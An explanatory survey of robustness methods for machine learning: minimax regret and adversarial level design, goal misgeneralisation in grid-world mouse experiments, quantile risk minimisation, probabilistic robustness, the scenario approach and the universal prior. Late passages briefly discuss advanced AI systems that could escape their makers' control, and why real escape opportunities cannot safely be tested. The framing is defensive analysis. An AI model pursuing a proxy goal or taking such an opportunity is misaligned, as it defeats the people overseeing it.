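
The forecaster may still do very badly. If every expert is wrong on 90 percent of days, the guarantee only limits her loss to 9,152 out of 10,000. She could lower that limit to about 1,163 by adding 100 experts who always predict the opposite of the original ones, but only because the original experts are so consistently wrong. If no expert has found a pattern, neither the experts nor their opposites help. The list of experts therefore reflects the designer's assumptions, as a list of environments does.

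The bound also requires the forecaster to learn the outcome after every prediction and to be able to start afresh the next day. An agent that has flooded a building by opening the wrong one of two valves cannot start afresh, even if it knows by the second day which expert to follow.

### An adversary that chooses the training levels

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, with rewards for good outcomes. Training often takes place in a simulator that can produce endless variations of a task, such as mazes with different walls. Researchers call each variation a level, which corresponds to an environment in the terms used so far. The usual method, domain randomisation, draws levels from a fixed distribution and trains the agent to increase its average return. The return is the total reward the agent collects, with later rewards counting for less.

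In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed regret-based environment design, in which a second program, the adversary, picks training levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible return. This shortfall is called regret. Suppose the levels are three mazes, the reward for reaching the goal is 1, and the agent succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts in the first maze, 20 percent in the second and none in the third, where walls enclose the goal. An adversary that minimised the agent's return would choose the third maze, and the agent would learn nothing from it. The regret there is zero, since no agent could do better. If the best agent always succeeds in the other two, the regrets are 0.1 and 0.8, so an adversary that maximises regret chooses the second maze, where the agent has the most to learn.

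*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) explains why this arrangement is appealing in theory. If the contest reaches an equilibrium, where neither program can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the agent has minimax regret over all the levels the adversary could have chosen. Training may not reach such an equilibrium, and the experiments below show several ways it can fall short.

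### When a proxy goal works in training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal. Mikulik considered this the more dangerous failure. In the paper's main example, a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese is usually in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour in training as the true goal. After deployment the cheese may be elsewhere, and a mouse that has learned the proxy goal will run efficiently to an empty corner.

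The theory sorts levels by whether behaviour in them could reveal the difference between the proxy goal and the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. It is *C*-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best possible return for the true goal. In training, a share $\alpha$ of the levels are distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After deployment, the share rises to $\beta$. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one.

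Real training stops before it finds the exact optimum, so both theorems cover policies within a margin $\varepsilon$ of it. The first concerns the average return and assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. Its return for the true goal after deployment is more than $\beta C$ below the best.

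To prove this, take a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level, sacrificing the true goal in the distinguishing levels. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average shortfall in training is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0.001$ and the margin is 0.01, this shortfall is far too small to notice. After deployment, with $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, the same policy falls short by more than 0.45. The theorem shows that such a policy is compatible with nearly perfect training, not that training will find it.

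The second theorem is that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret also has an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible after deployment, whichever levels become common. In this setting the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can in principle act optimally in all of them. The lowest worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it falls short of the best return by at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over any mix of levels.

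The proof is short because its premise is strong. A margin of 0.01 in average return allows total failure in one level out of a hundred, whereas the same margin in worst-case regret allows a shortfall of only 0.01 in any level, which is much harder to achieve. With exact optimisation the two objectives would agree, because a policy with the highest possible average return must be the best one in every level with nonzero probability. The argument for using regret depends on what happens when training stops before reaching the optimum, as it always does in practice.

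If the adversary finds only levels that are close to the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far those levels fall short of it. If the agent cannot see which level it is in, the lowest achievable worst-case regret may be well above zero, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. For an agent with two valves it cannot tell apart, the guarantee would allow a shortfall of one half even after perfect training.

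Minimising the worst loss is not an adequate substitute for minimising the worst regret. If a single maze in the set has walls all round the cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so one that always runs to the corner scores as well as one that seeks the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirm that minimising the worst loss permits goal misgeneralisation when some levels have a low maximum return.

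### Three grid worlds

They tested the theory in three simple simulated worlds:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the maze also contains a dish, which in ordinary training levels is in the same place as the cheese. The proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys and spends them to open chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse with the wrong goal wastes its time on keys it doesn't need.

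The share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as extra comparisons. The tests used only distinguishing levels.

Domain randomisation trained directly on this distribution, while the two regret methods started with levels drawn from it. Prioritised level replay estimates the agent's regret in each level and stores the levels with the highest estimates for training. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed levels if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

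Both need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the true maximum with an algorithm written for each world. Such an algorithm would not be available for most real tasks.

With domain randomisation, the mouse learned the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 percent of training. In Cheese on a Dish, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. Below these thresholds, the mouse still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so it had not become incompetent. Training for much longer helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

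In Cheese in the Corner, all versions of the regret methods led to the right goal at a share of 1 percent, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the true maximum did well in all three worlds at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000. Every other combination failed in at least one world when the share fell below some threshold above zero. Prioritised replay with the practical estimate was the least robust overall.

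Replay can only repeat levels it has already drawn, so if distinguishing levels never turn up, it has none to repeat. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL's changes to create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation even when the original distribution contained none.

The clearest failure also came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose the mouse usually opens one of the three chests in a distinguishing level and has never opened more. One chest then counts as the best possible result, so the estimated regret is about zero, although a better mouse would open all three. In an ordinary level with ten chests, the mouse is more likely to do unusually well by chance, which raises the estimate. The adversary therefore tends to choose ordinary levels, and ACCEL makes the problem worse by producing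 more of them.

### Reachable levels and correct rewards

The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal or recognise the levels that reveal it, but the method does require that the adversary can reach those levels and that the reward in them is right. It is plausible that the adversary can reach them when the agent is a mouse in a simulator, but much less so when it is an AI system whose designers cannot simulate the situation they are worried about. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy goal has no regret in any of them, and no search through them will expose it. For that case Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

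The second assumption deserves at least as much attention. Suppose the reward function mistakenly rewards the mouse for running into a wall in one level out of 100,000. Domain randomisation would hardly ever show the mouse that level. But a mouse that ignores the wall has high regret under the mistaken reward, so a good adversary would keep presenting such levels until the mouse learned to run into the wall. Searching for rare levels with high regret therefore also means searching for mistakes in the reward, and people are least likely to have checked the reward in rare situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and leave it to future work to treat the true goal as uncertain there.

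They are hopeful about more capable systems, because an AI that is better at its task should also make a better adversary. The failure in Keys and Chests is a reason for caution, because the more flexible adversary did worse there than the simpler one when both relied on the same biased estimate.

### Poor estimates and stalled training

Rutherford and colleagues found similar trouble with regret estimates in a simulated robot navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved, and compared the success rates with two common estimates of regret. One estimate subtracts the return that the agent predicts for itself from the highest return it has reached in the level. It correlated slightly with the success rate and not at all with a measure of how much the robot could still learn. The other estimate averages the amounts by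 which the agent does better than it predicted during an attempt. It correlated only weakly with that measure, and also gave high scores to many levels that the robot had mastered. As a result, much of the training went into levels where the robot had little left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot, which sees only part of its surroundings, is bad at predicting its own return.

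They attribute this to the estimates, not to regret itself, which worked well where they could calculate it. As a practical alternative, they train on levels where $p(1-p)$ is high, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This value is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times out of ten, and zero for one it always or never solves. The method draws random levels, keeps those with the highest values, and mixes them with new random levels in training. It beat the existing methods in four sets of tasks.

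It is unclear whether this would help against goal misgeneralisation. If a mouse always runs to the corner and never finds the cheese when it is elsewhere, its success rate is zero in the levels that would correct it. Those levels therefore have a $p(1-p)$ of zero, although their regret is as high as it can be. The measure would select them only if the mouse sometimes found the cheese by accident.

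Michael Beukman and colleagues raised a separate objection in 2024, which applies even if the regret estimates are perfect. Suppose an agent trains on mazes and also on levels with two indistinguishable valves, where its regret cannot fall below one half. Once the agent reaches that limit, the adversary keeps choosing the valve levels because regret is highest there. The agent may still have a regret of 0.3 in some mazes that it could reduce to zero with practice, but it no longer trains on them. Reducing that regret would not count as an improvement under the minimax criterion, because the largest regret would still be one half.

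Their remedy is to refine the criterion. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, it keeps its behaviour in the levels that set that limit and minimises the largest regret in the remaining levels. The problem doesn't arise in the setting of the second theorem, where the agent can see its level and the regret can fall to zero everywhere.

### Controlling regret for every size of the set

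A designer who starts from a prediction usually has to decide how wrong it might be, and the perturbation set then contains everything within that distance. This is difficult with modern machine learning systems, whose predictions are often accurate but have no useful limit on their errors. Kurtz and van Parys argue that minimax regret is a poor answer to this difficulty because it can be too optimistic. A small example with fictitious costs shows how, using four plans and three scenarios, one of which is the predicted one. "Gap" means how much a plan's worst cost exceeds the lowest worst cost of any plan, first if the set contains only the prediction and then if it contains all three scenarios.

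| Plan | Good scenario | Predicted | Bad scenario | Largest regret | Gap, prediction only | Gap, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | **10** | 20 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 11 | 22 | **4** | 1 | 4 |
| C | 15 | 15 | **18** | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 11 | 19 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who trusts the prediction picks A, and someone who minimises the worst cost picks C. Minimax regret picks B, which costs more than A in both the predicted and the bad scenario but saves 5 in the good one. A company may think that a fair exchange, but it is a strange result for a criterion meant to protect. Kurtz and van Parys construct a similar case about where to put a hub for scattered customers. In their case, the location with the smallest maximum regret has a higher worst-case cost than the location based on the prediction alone, whatever the size of the set.

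They propose to control the gap instead, for all sizes of the set at once. Let $\mathcal{P}_\gamma$ contain every scenario within a distance $\gamma$ of the prediction, and let $f(x,p)$ be the cost of plan $x$ in scenario $p$. The gap, which they call adversarial regret, is

$$A(x,\gamma) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_\gamma} f(x,p) - \min_{x'} \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_\gamma} f(x',p)$$

Globalised adversarial regret optimisation finds the plan with the smallest number $\alpha$ such that $A(x,\gamma) \leq \alpha\,\phi(\gamma)$ for every $\gamma$. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the share of distinguishing levels. The designer chooses the function $\phi$, which sets how much larger the gap may become as the prediction gets worse. With $\phi = 1$, the method picks D in the table, because D's gap is never more than 1. The designer doesn't have to say in advance how far the prediction can be trusted.

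The criticism of minimax regret applies when improving one scenario makes another worse. It has little force in the setting of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem, where one policy can be the best in every level and so have no regret of either kind. A more general difficulty, which Kurtz and van Parys note, is that minimising the largest ordinary regret can be intractable even when the original problem is a simple linear one. For their own criterion, they give exact solutions in some special cases and approximate methods for the rest.

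They don't guarantee that $\alpha$ will be small. If customers may live at any distance along an endless road, the gap of every fixed hub grows without limit as the set expands, so no constant can bound it. The designer then has to let $\phi$ grow with the prediction's error, for example as $(1+\gamma)^2$. This keeps the guarantee tight when the prediction is nearly right and allows a large gap when it is badly wrong.

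## Weighting environments by how likely they are

Minimax regret and Wald's rule both ignore how often an environment comes up. A maze that an agent meets once in a million years counts as much as one it meets every day. An alternative is to accept failure in a small share of environments and require good performance in the rest.

This approach has a precedent in computer science. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programming problems, takes exponentially long on some contrived inputs, but it has been fast in practice for decades. In 2004, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the expected running time is modest when small random errors disturb the input. The slow inputs are so isolated that they rarely come up in practice.

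### Quantile risk minimisation

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, apply the same idea to systems that have to work in new environments. They assume that there is a probability distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ over environments, and that the training and test environments are independent draws from it. In one of their experiments, each environment is a camera trap, a camera that photographs passing animals, so $\mathbb{Q}$ describes which cameras a system is likely to meet. The designer picks a probability $\alpha$, such as 0.95, and looks for the system with the lowest risk level $t$ that it stays within with that probability:

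$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e \sim \mathbb{Q}}\big\{R_e(\theta) \leq t\big\} \geq \alpha$$

S was the best of the four systems in the first example when judged by this quantile. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the criterion uses the median environment. With $\alpha = 1$, it uses the worst case again, but excludes environments with zero probability.

Nobody knows $\mathbb{Q}$, and a distribution over all possible forests or hospitals would be very hard to write down. But the criterion only needs to know how a system's risks are distributed, and each risk is a single number. The algorithm therefore estimates a curve over these numbers:

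1. Compute the system's average loss in each training environment.
2. Put a small bell curve around each of these risks and average the curves. The result is a smooth estimate of how likely each risk is.
3. Find the risk level that has a share $\alpha$ of the smooth curve below it.
4. Adjust the system's parameters to lower that level, and go back to step 1.

Without the smoothing, the estimate would give no probability to any risk above the largest one seen in training. The bell curves add a tail beyond that risk. Its length depends on the width of the curves, which the designer sets by a rule of thumb, so the data have little influence on this part of the estimate.

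A simpler version fits one bell curve to all the training risks. If their mean is $\hat\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\hat\sigma$, the estimated quantile is

$$\hat\mu + \hat\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 0 for the median, about 1.64 for 95 percent and about 2.33 for 99 percent. Take the coloured digits again. The colour rule has training risks of 0.20 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.071. The shape rule has a risk of 0.25 in both environments. The colour rule has the lower estimate until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.92, and beyond that the shape rule does. Like the variance penalty, the method can therefore prefer a rule that is worse in both training environments.

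The same bell curve gives the colour rule a chance of less than one in a trillion trillion of reaching a risk of 0.90, but that is its actual risk in the test environment. The curve is therefore not a reliable forecast. The method picks the right rule here because it penalises differences between environments, not because it has estimated how likely the test environment is.

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, these differences matter more, and the method chooses the predictor with the lowest risk that is the same in every environment. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this can identify the causal predictor in a linear system if that predictor has the same risk everywhere. It is enough to have one ordinary environment and, for each input, one environment where that input is set to a fixed value. With 20 inputs, that makes 21 environments, compared with 60 under the conditions of Krueger and colleagues'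 theorem.

At this end of the scale, however, $\alpha$ has little to do with probability. In the experiments with coloured digits, it ranged from $1 - e^{-100}$ to $1 - e^{-1000}$. Taken literally, even the lowest of these values means allowing failure in fewer than one environment in $10^{43}$, based on data from only two environments. The method reached a test accuracy of 71.4 percent if ordinary training came first and 53.4 percent if it didn't. Also after ordinary training, the variance penalty reached 71.6 percent and invariant risk minimisation 69.7 percent. A system trained on digits without colour reached 72.1 percent. As in the earlier comparison, the settings for all these methods were tuned on data from the test environment.

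### Many environments, not only many examples

The main theorem concerns $m$ training environments with $n$ examples from each. Let $F_\theta^{-1}(\alpha)$ be the true quantile of a system's risk and $\hat F_\theta^{-1}(\alpha)$ the estimate. In its simplified form, the theorem states that, with high probability and for all candidate systems at once,

$$\big|F_\theta^{-1}(\alpha - \varepsilon_2) - \hat F_\theta^{-1}(\alpha)\big| \leq \varepsilon_1$$

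The error $\varepsilon_1$ in the risk shrinks as $n$ grows, but the error $\varepsilon_2$ in the probability shrinks only as $m$ grows. Suppose the estimated 95 percent quantile is 3 and $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.1. Even with unlimited examples from each environment, the designer can conclude only that the system's risk is at most 3 in 85 percent of environments.

An inequality used in the proof gives a rough idea of how many environments are needed. For one fixed system whose risks are known exactly, the share of the $m$ training environments in which its risk is below any given level is within $\varepsilon$ of the true share with a probability of at least $1 - 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence takes 738 environments. With ten environments the margin is 43 points, however many photographs each one supplies. Choosing among many systems takes more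 environments, because some systems will do well in the training environments only by luck.

### Camera traps and molecules

Few datasets have enough environments to measure a quantile. One that comes close has photographs of 182 animal species, taken by 243 camera traps for training and 48 others for testing. The figures are risks on the test cameras, so lower is better.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst |
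|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | **0.98** | **0.63** | **1.81** | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | **3.44** | **3.55** |

Training for the 90 percent quantile of risk gave the lowest risk at that quantile, and training for the 99 percent quantile gave the lowest risks at the highest quantiles. Group DRO, which minimizes the risk on the worst training camera, did worse than ordinary training even on the worst test camera. Training for a low quantile also gave poor results, with a mean risk of 2.03 at $\alpha = 0.25$, which lets the system neglect three quarters of the cameras.

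With 48 test cameras, the last two columns depend on only one or two of them. The lower means are also a surprise, since the method doesn't try to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that there may be too few test cameras, or that they may not come from the same distribution as the training cameras, since test environments in this benchmark suite tend to be harder. If the distributions do differ, the method did well even though its main assumption was false, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

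Another collection divides molecules into 44,930 training environments and 43,793 test environments. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the worst test risk fell from 16.04 to 7.16 and the 90 percent quantile from 0.13 to 0.11, while the mean rose slightly from 0.051 to 0.053. The theorem requires both many environments and enough data in each to measure its risk accurately. This collection has many environments, but they contain only 3.6 molecules each on average, which is far too few.

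Most benchmarks have far fewer environments. Five image collections had only four or six each, too few to measure a 95 percent quantile. On these, the method had an average accuracy of 64.1 percent, compared with 63.3 for empirical risk minimisation and 64.6 for the best other method in the table.

### Robustness to most changes of an input

Similar reasoning applies to small changes to a single photograph within one environment. Adversarial training prepares a system for the worst change within a limit. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead put a probability distribution, such as a uniform one, over the allowed changes and ignore a small share $\rho$ of them. The system then counts as failing on a photograph only if more than a share $\rho$ of the changes lead to a wrong answer.

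Weighting environments by how likely they are can greatly reduce the safety margin a system needs. In the earlier example of a classifier with 10,000 pixels, an opponent could lower the sum by 5 with changes of 0.05 per pixel. If the changes are random instead, most of them cancel out, and the sum moves with a standard deviation of about 0.029. A margin of 0.07 is then enough to withstand 99 percent of the changes, compared with the margin of 5 needed to withstand all of them.

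Robey and colleagues prove a result of this kind for linear classifiers and two normally distributed classes in $d$ dimensions. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero, the gap between the best achievable robust error and the lowest possible ordinary error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$. At $\rho = 0$, which is adversarial robustness, the gap doesn't vanish as $d$ grows. They also construct problems where the number of examples needed for adversarial robustness grows with $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$, where $\rho_0$ is a small tolerance, but a constant number is enough if the learner may ignore a share $\rho_0$ of the changes. These problems were specially constructed, so the reduction may not be typical.

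A quantile is awkward to optimise directly, so their algorithm minimises an upper bound on it, the conditional value at risk of random changes to each photograph. The program only has to draw these changes at random, so training is much cheaper than a search for the worst one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the accuracies in percent were:

| Training | Unchanged photographs | Right under at least 99% of random changes | Under attack |
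|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83 | 82.90 | **50.02** |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | **88.55** | 0.71 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by about ten points, while the probabilistic method lowered it by less than one. The probabilistic method also beat the best alternative by 5.65 points on the measure it was designed for. Its lead was smaller on photographs of house numbers (91.74 to 89.92 percent) and very small on handwritten digits (98.54 to 98.34 percent).

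### The scenario approach

Control engineers have a method with a cleaner guarantee. Suppose the newsagent never wants to turn a customer away. She looks up the demand on 99 past days and orders enough papers for the busiest one. Demand on a new day can exceed her order only if that day is the busiest of all 100. If the days are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the busiest, so her chance of running short is at most 1 percent, whatever the shape of the distribution.

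The scenario approach extends this to designs with several adjustable numbers. The designer draws $N$ scenarios at random, each of which imposes a constraint, and picks the best design that meets all of them. The basic theory requires the problem to be convex, which implies that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. With $d$ adjustable numbers, at most $d$ of the constraints then determine the solution, and removing any of the others would not change it. The design can violate a new scenario's constraint only if that constraint would be one of the determining ones among all $N + 1$. By the same symmetry as before, the chance of this is at most $d/(N+1)$, or about 1 percent for ten adjustable numbers and 1,000 scenarios.

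That figure is an average over all the samples the designer might have drawn, and a particular sample may be unlucky. In 2008, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti published a sharper result. Let $V$ be the probability that a new scenario violates the chosen design. Then

$$\Pr\{V > \varepsilon\} \leq \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

For ten numbers and 1,000 scenarios, $V$ is below about 1.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. The bound cannot be improved in general, because its two sides are equal for a class of convex problems. The designer can also discard some scenarios to get a better design, in return for a weaker guarantee. This resembles lowering $\alpha$ in quantile risk minimisation.

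The bound is useless for a typical neural network, because the training problem isn't convex and the right-hand side is 1 whenever the parameters outnumber the scenarios. Later versions use the number of scenarios that determine the solution, counted after the designer has found it, which may be far smaller than $d$. Researchers are still working on extending the bound to nonconvex problems.

### Only the situations that happen

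One commenter on *Refactoring Alignment (attempt #2)* took the less formal view that a system has to be right only in situations that actually happen. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* sets a similar standard for AI systems that might turn against their makers. Such a system should behave safely on every input it actually receives that gives it a chance to turn against them.

Nobody knows in advance which situations will happen, so this standard needs something that limits the possibilities. The commenter relied on periodic retraining for this. Methods such as adversarial training would then only have to protect against moderate shifts between retrainings.

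A designer who knows how fast the environment can change can limit the rise in a system's risk without predicting the direction of the change. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the environment changes by a total variation distance of at most 0.005 a month. The system's risk can then rise by at most 0.005 a month. If retraining brings the risk back to its original level each time, yearly retraining limits the increase to at most 0.06, and monthly retraining limits it to at most 0.005.

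The limit on speed is a strong assumption, since moving a camera from a pasture to a beach changes every photograph at once. The makers also have to notice the failures and find the right answers before they can retrain, and the failures in the meantime have to be tolerable. Some are not, such as when an agent opens the wrong valve and floods the building.

The risk from rare environments also accumulates over time. If each month a system has an independent 1 percent chance of meeting an environment it can't handle, the chance that it meets at least one in ten years is about 70 percent. Retraining reduces this risk only if it lowers the monthly chance, which it may not do for an environment that has never come up.

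### When future environments are not drawn like past ones

All these guarantees except the retraining argument, which allows slow drift, assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this is rarely true of environments. Hospitals, for instance, share funders and service providers. If 100 hospitals belong to five chains and each chain uses one type of scanner, a designer who wants to know about new scanners has closer to five independent draws than 100.

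They suggest collecting the data differently. A designer could pick 100 US hospitals at random, train on their data with the desired $\alpha$ and deploy the system in all US hospitals, where it should succeed with a probability of roughly $\alpha$. This is about the best case for the approach, because a list of hospitals exists and the designer can draw from it at random. Even so, the inequality from the previous calculation leaves a margin of nearly 14 points with 100 hospitals, and the guarantee doesn't cover a hospital that opens next year. Still, a designer can at least arrange random sampling, whereas rival methods rely on the assumption that only certain kinds of shift can happen, which is hard to justify and impossible to test.

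Weighting environments by how likely they are doesn't help if the system itself changes which environments occur. Suppose a navigation app learns from past traffic that the northern road is clear on 95 percent of mornings. If the app sends every driver there, the northern road jams. Its makers retrain it on the new data, so it sends everyone south, and the southern road jams. The app's recommendation may be wrong every morning however often they retrain it, because each new version creates the traffic that makes it wrong. The distribution over environments then depends on the system, so risks measured before deployment were measured under a different distribution.

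An opponent can do more damage than random changes. The probabilistically robust classifier for CIFAR-10 correctly classified 88.55 percent of the photographs under at least 99 percent of random changes, but its accuracy was only 0.71 percent under attacks within the same limit. Even an opponent who just tries random changes needs only 100 attempts on average to find a failure that has a probability of 1 percent. A small $\rho$ therefore protects against noise, but if someone is looking for the system's failures, the designer needs worst-case robustness.

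Some environments can't safely appear in the training sample. *Giving AIs safe motivations* makes this point about advanced AI systems that could escape their makers' control if they chose to. To check directly whether such a system would reject the opportunity, its makers would have to give it a real one, and a failed test could be the disaster they wanted to prevent. They can test it with harmless imitations, but then the environments in training and in use are not drawn from the same distribution. If real opportunities have zero probability in training and positive probability in use, the estimated quantile gives no information about how the system would behave in them, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

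## Weighting environments by simplicity

When nobody can sample the environments that matter, their probabilities need another source. A commenter on *Refactoring Alignment (attempt #2)* suggested basing them on simplicity, so that every environment a computer could simulate gets some weight, but those with longer descriptions get less. This is attractive for robustness because the designer doesn't have to list the environments, and so can't forget to include one.

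### The shortest program

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a way to measure simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal computer, which is one that can imitate any other computer. A row of a million ones has very low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because usually no program much shorter than the list of results can output them.

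Simple objects are rare, since there are fewer than $2^k$ programs shorter than $k$ bits. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

The universal prior gives an object a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The weights sum to at most one because no program may be the beginning of another. Tossing a coin for each bit of a program gives nearly the same weights, because a particular program of $K$ bits then comes up with probability $2^{-K}$. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, consider the universal prior a more natural way to express ignorance than giving every outcome the same weight. They argue that if some unknown program generates the world, we should treat the possible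 programs alike.

### A bound for every computable environment

Suppose an environment produces an endless sequence of zeros and ones, perhaps with some randomness, and a predictor states the probability that the next bit is a one. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution over sequences and $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program that computes it. Solomonoff's predictor mixes all computable distributions $\nu$ according to their weights:

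$$M(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that the sequence starts with the string $x$. (For technical reasons, the sum also includes programs that may stop producing output.) In 1978, Solomonoff published a proof that the predictor's total error is finite in every computable environment:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(1 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \leq \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

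Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$. The proof resembles the one for Hedge, where the total weight of the experts could not be smaller than the weight of the best one:

1. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so $M(x) \geq 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every string $x$.
2. The logarithm of $\mu(x)/M(x)$ is therefore at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, and so is its average.
3. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit. The expected value of each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities for that bit.
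4. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a one. Dividing by two gives the bound.

For an environment with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347, even over infinitely many predictions. The expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700, and after a billion predictions the average squared error is below one in a million. If the environment has no randomness and the predictor always names the bit it considers more likely, it makes at most 1,000 mistakes, because each mistake at least halves $M(x)$, which can never fall below $2^{-1000}$.

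The predictor doesn't need to be given the environment or its complexity. Because it includes infinitely many environments, the bound on its total squared error grows with the complexity of the true one. For a million coin tosses fixed in advance, the bound is useless because it is about 347,000, while always answering one half gives a total squared error of 250,000.

### How large is the free lunch?

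The average form of the no-free-lunch theorem weights all labellings equally, so almost all of the weight goes to labellings that are close to incompressible. The universal prior shifts the weight to labellings with a pattern.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner then does better than chance. They leave a fixed number of inputs unlabelled and let the number of labelled ones grow. If every training label is a one, their learner answers one for the remaining inputs. Describing the rule "always one" takes a fixed number of bits, but describing a rule with an exception includes specifying where the exception is, which takes more bits as the number of inputs grows. Rules with exceptions therefore lose nearly all their weight relative to the simple rule. If the training labels are not all ones, the learner gives every unseen input the same answer, whichever is better on average. Its expected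 error is below one half, but possibly only slightly, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

They get a more useful guarantee for a learner that picks the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. Let $n$ be the number of inputs, $\theta$ the share with labels and $K$ the complexity of the true labelling. If $\theta$ is small, $n$ is large and the list of inputs is itself simple, the share of wrong answers on the other inputs is at most about

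$$\frac{2K}{n\theta}$$

With a million inputs, 10 percent of them labelled, and a 1,000-bit rule, this comes to 2 percent. The figure leaves out constants that Lattimore and Hutter estimate at a few hundred bits.

This guarantee requires a broad selection of training examples, such as one chosen by coin tosses. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the sixteen four-bit strings in numerical order, where the correct label is the first bit. The first eight strings are all labelled zero, so for a learner that sees only those, the simplest rule is probably "always zero", which is wrong for the other eight. With a random selection, the learner would probably find the right rule. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that any learner would do well without good training data, even under the universal prior.

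The pasture photographs are a bad selection in this sense, because rules based on horns, grass, both or either one all fitted them. Suppose "horns" takes as many bits as "grass", and "and" takes as many as "or". All four classifiers then still get one out of two unseen photographs right on average, as they do under equal weights. To do better, the designer needs a language in which "horns" takes fewer bits than "grass". For a program that reads pixels, the opposite may be true, since detecting a green background takes less code than recognising a horn. Simplicity would then favour the grass rule, which fails on the beach.

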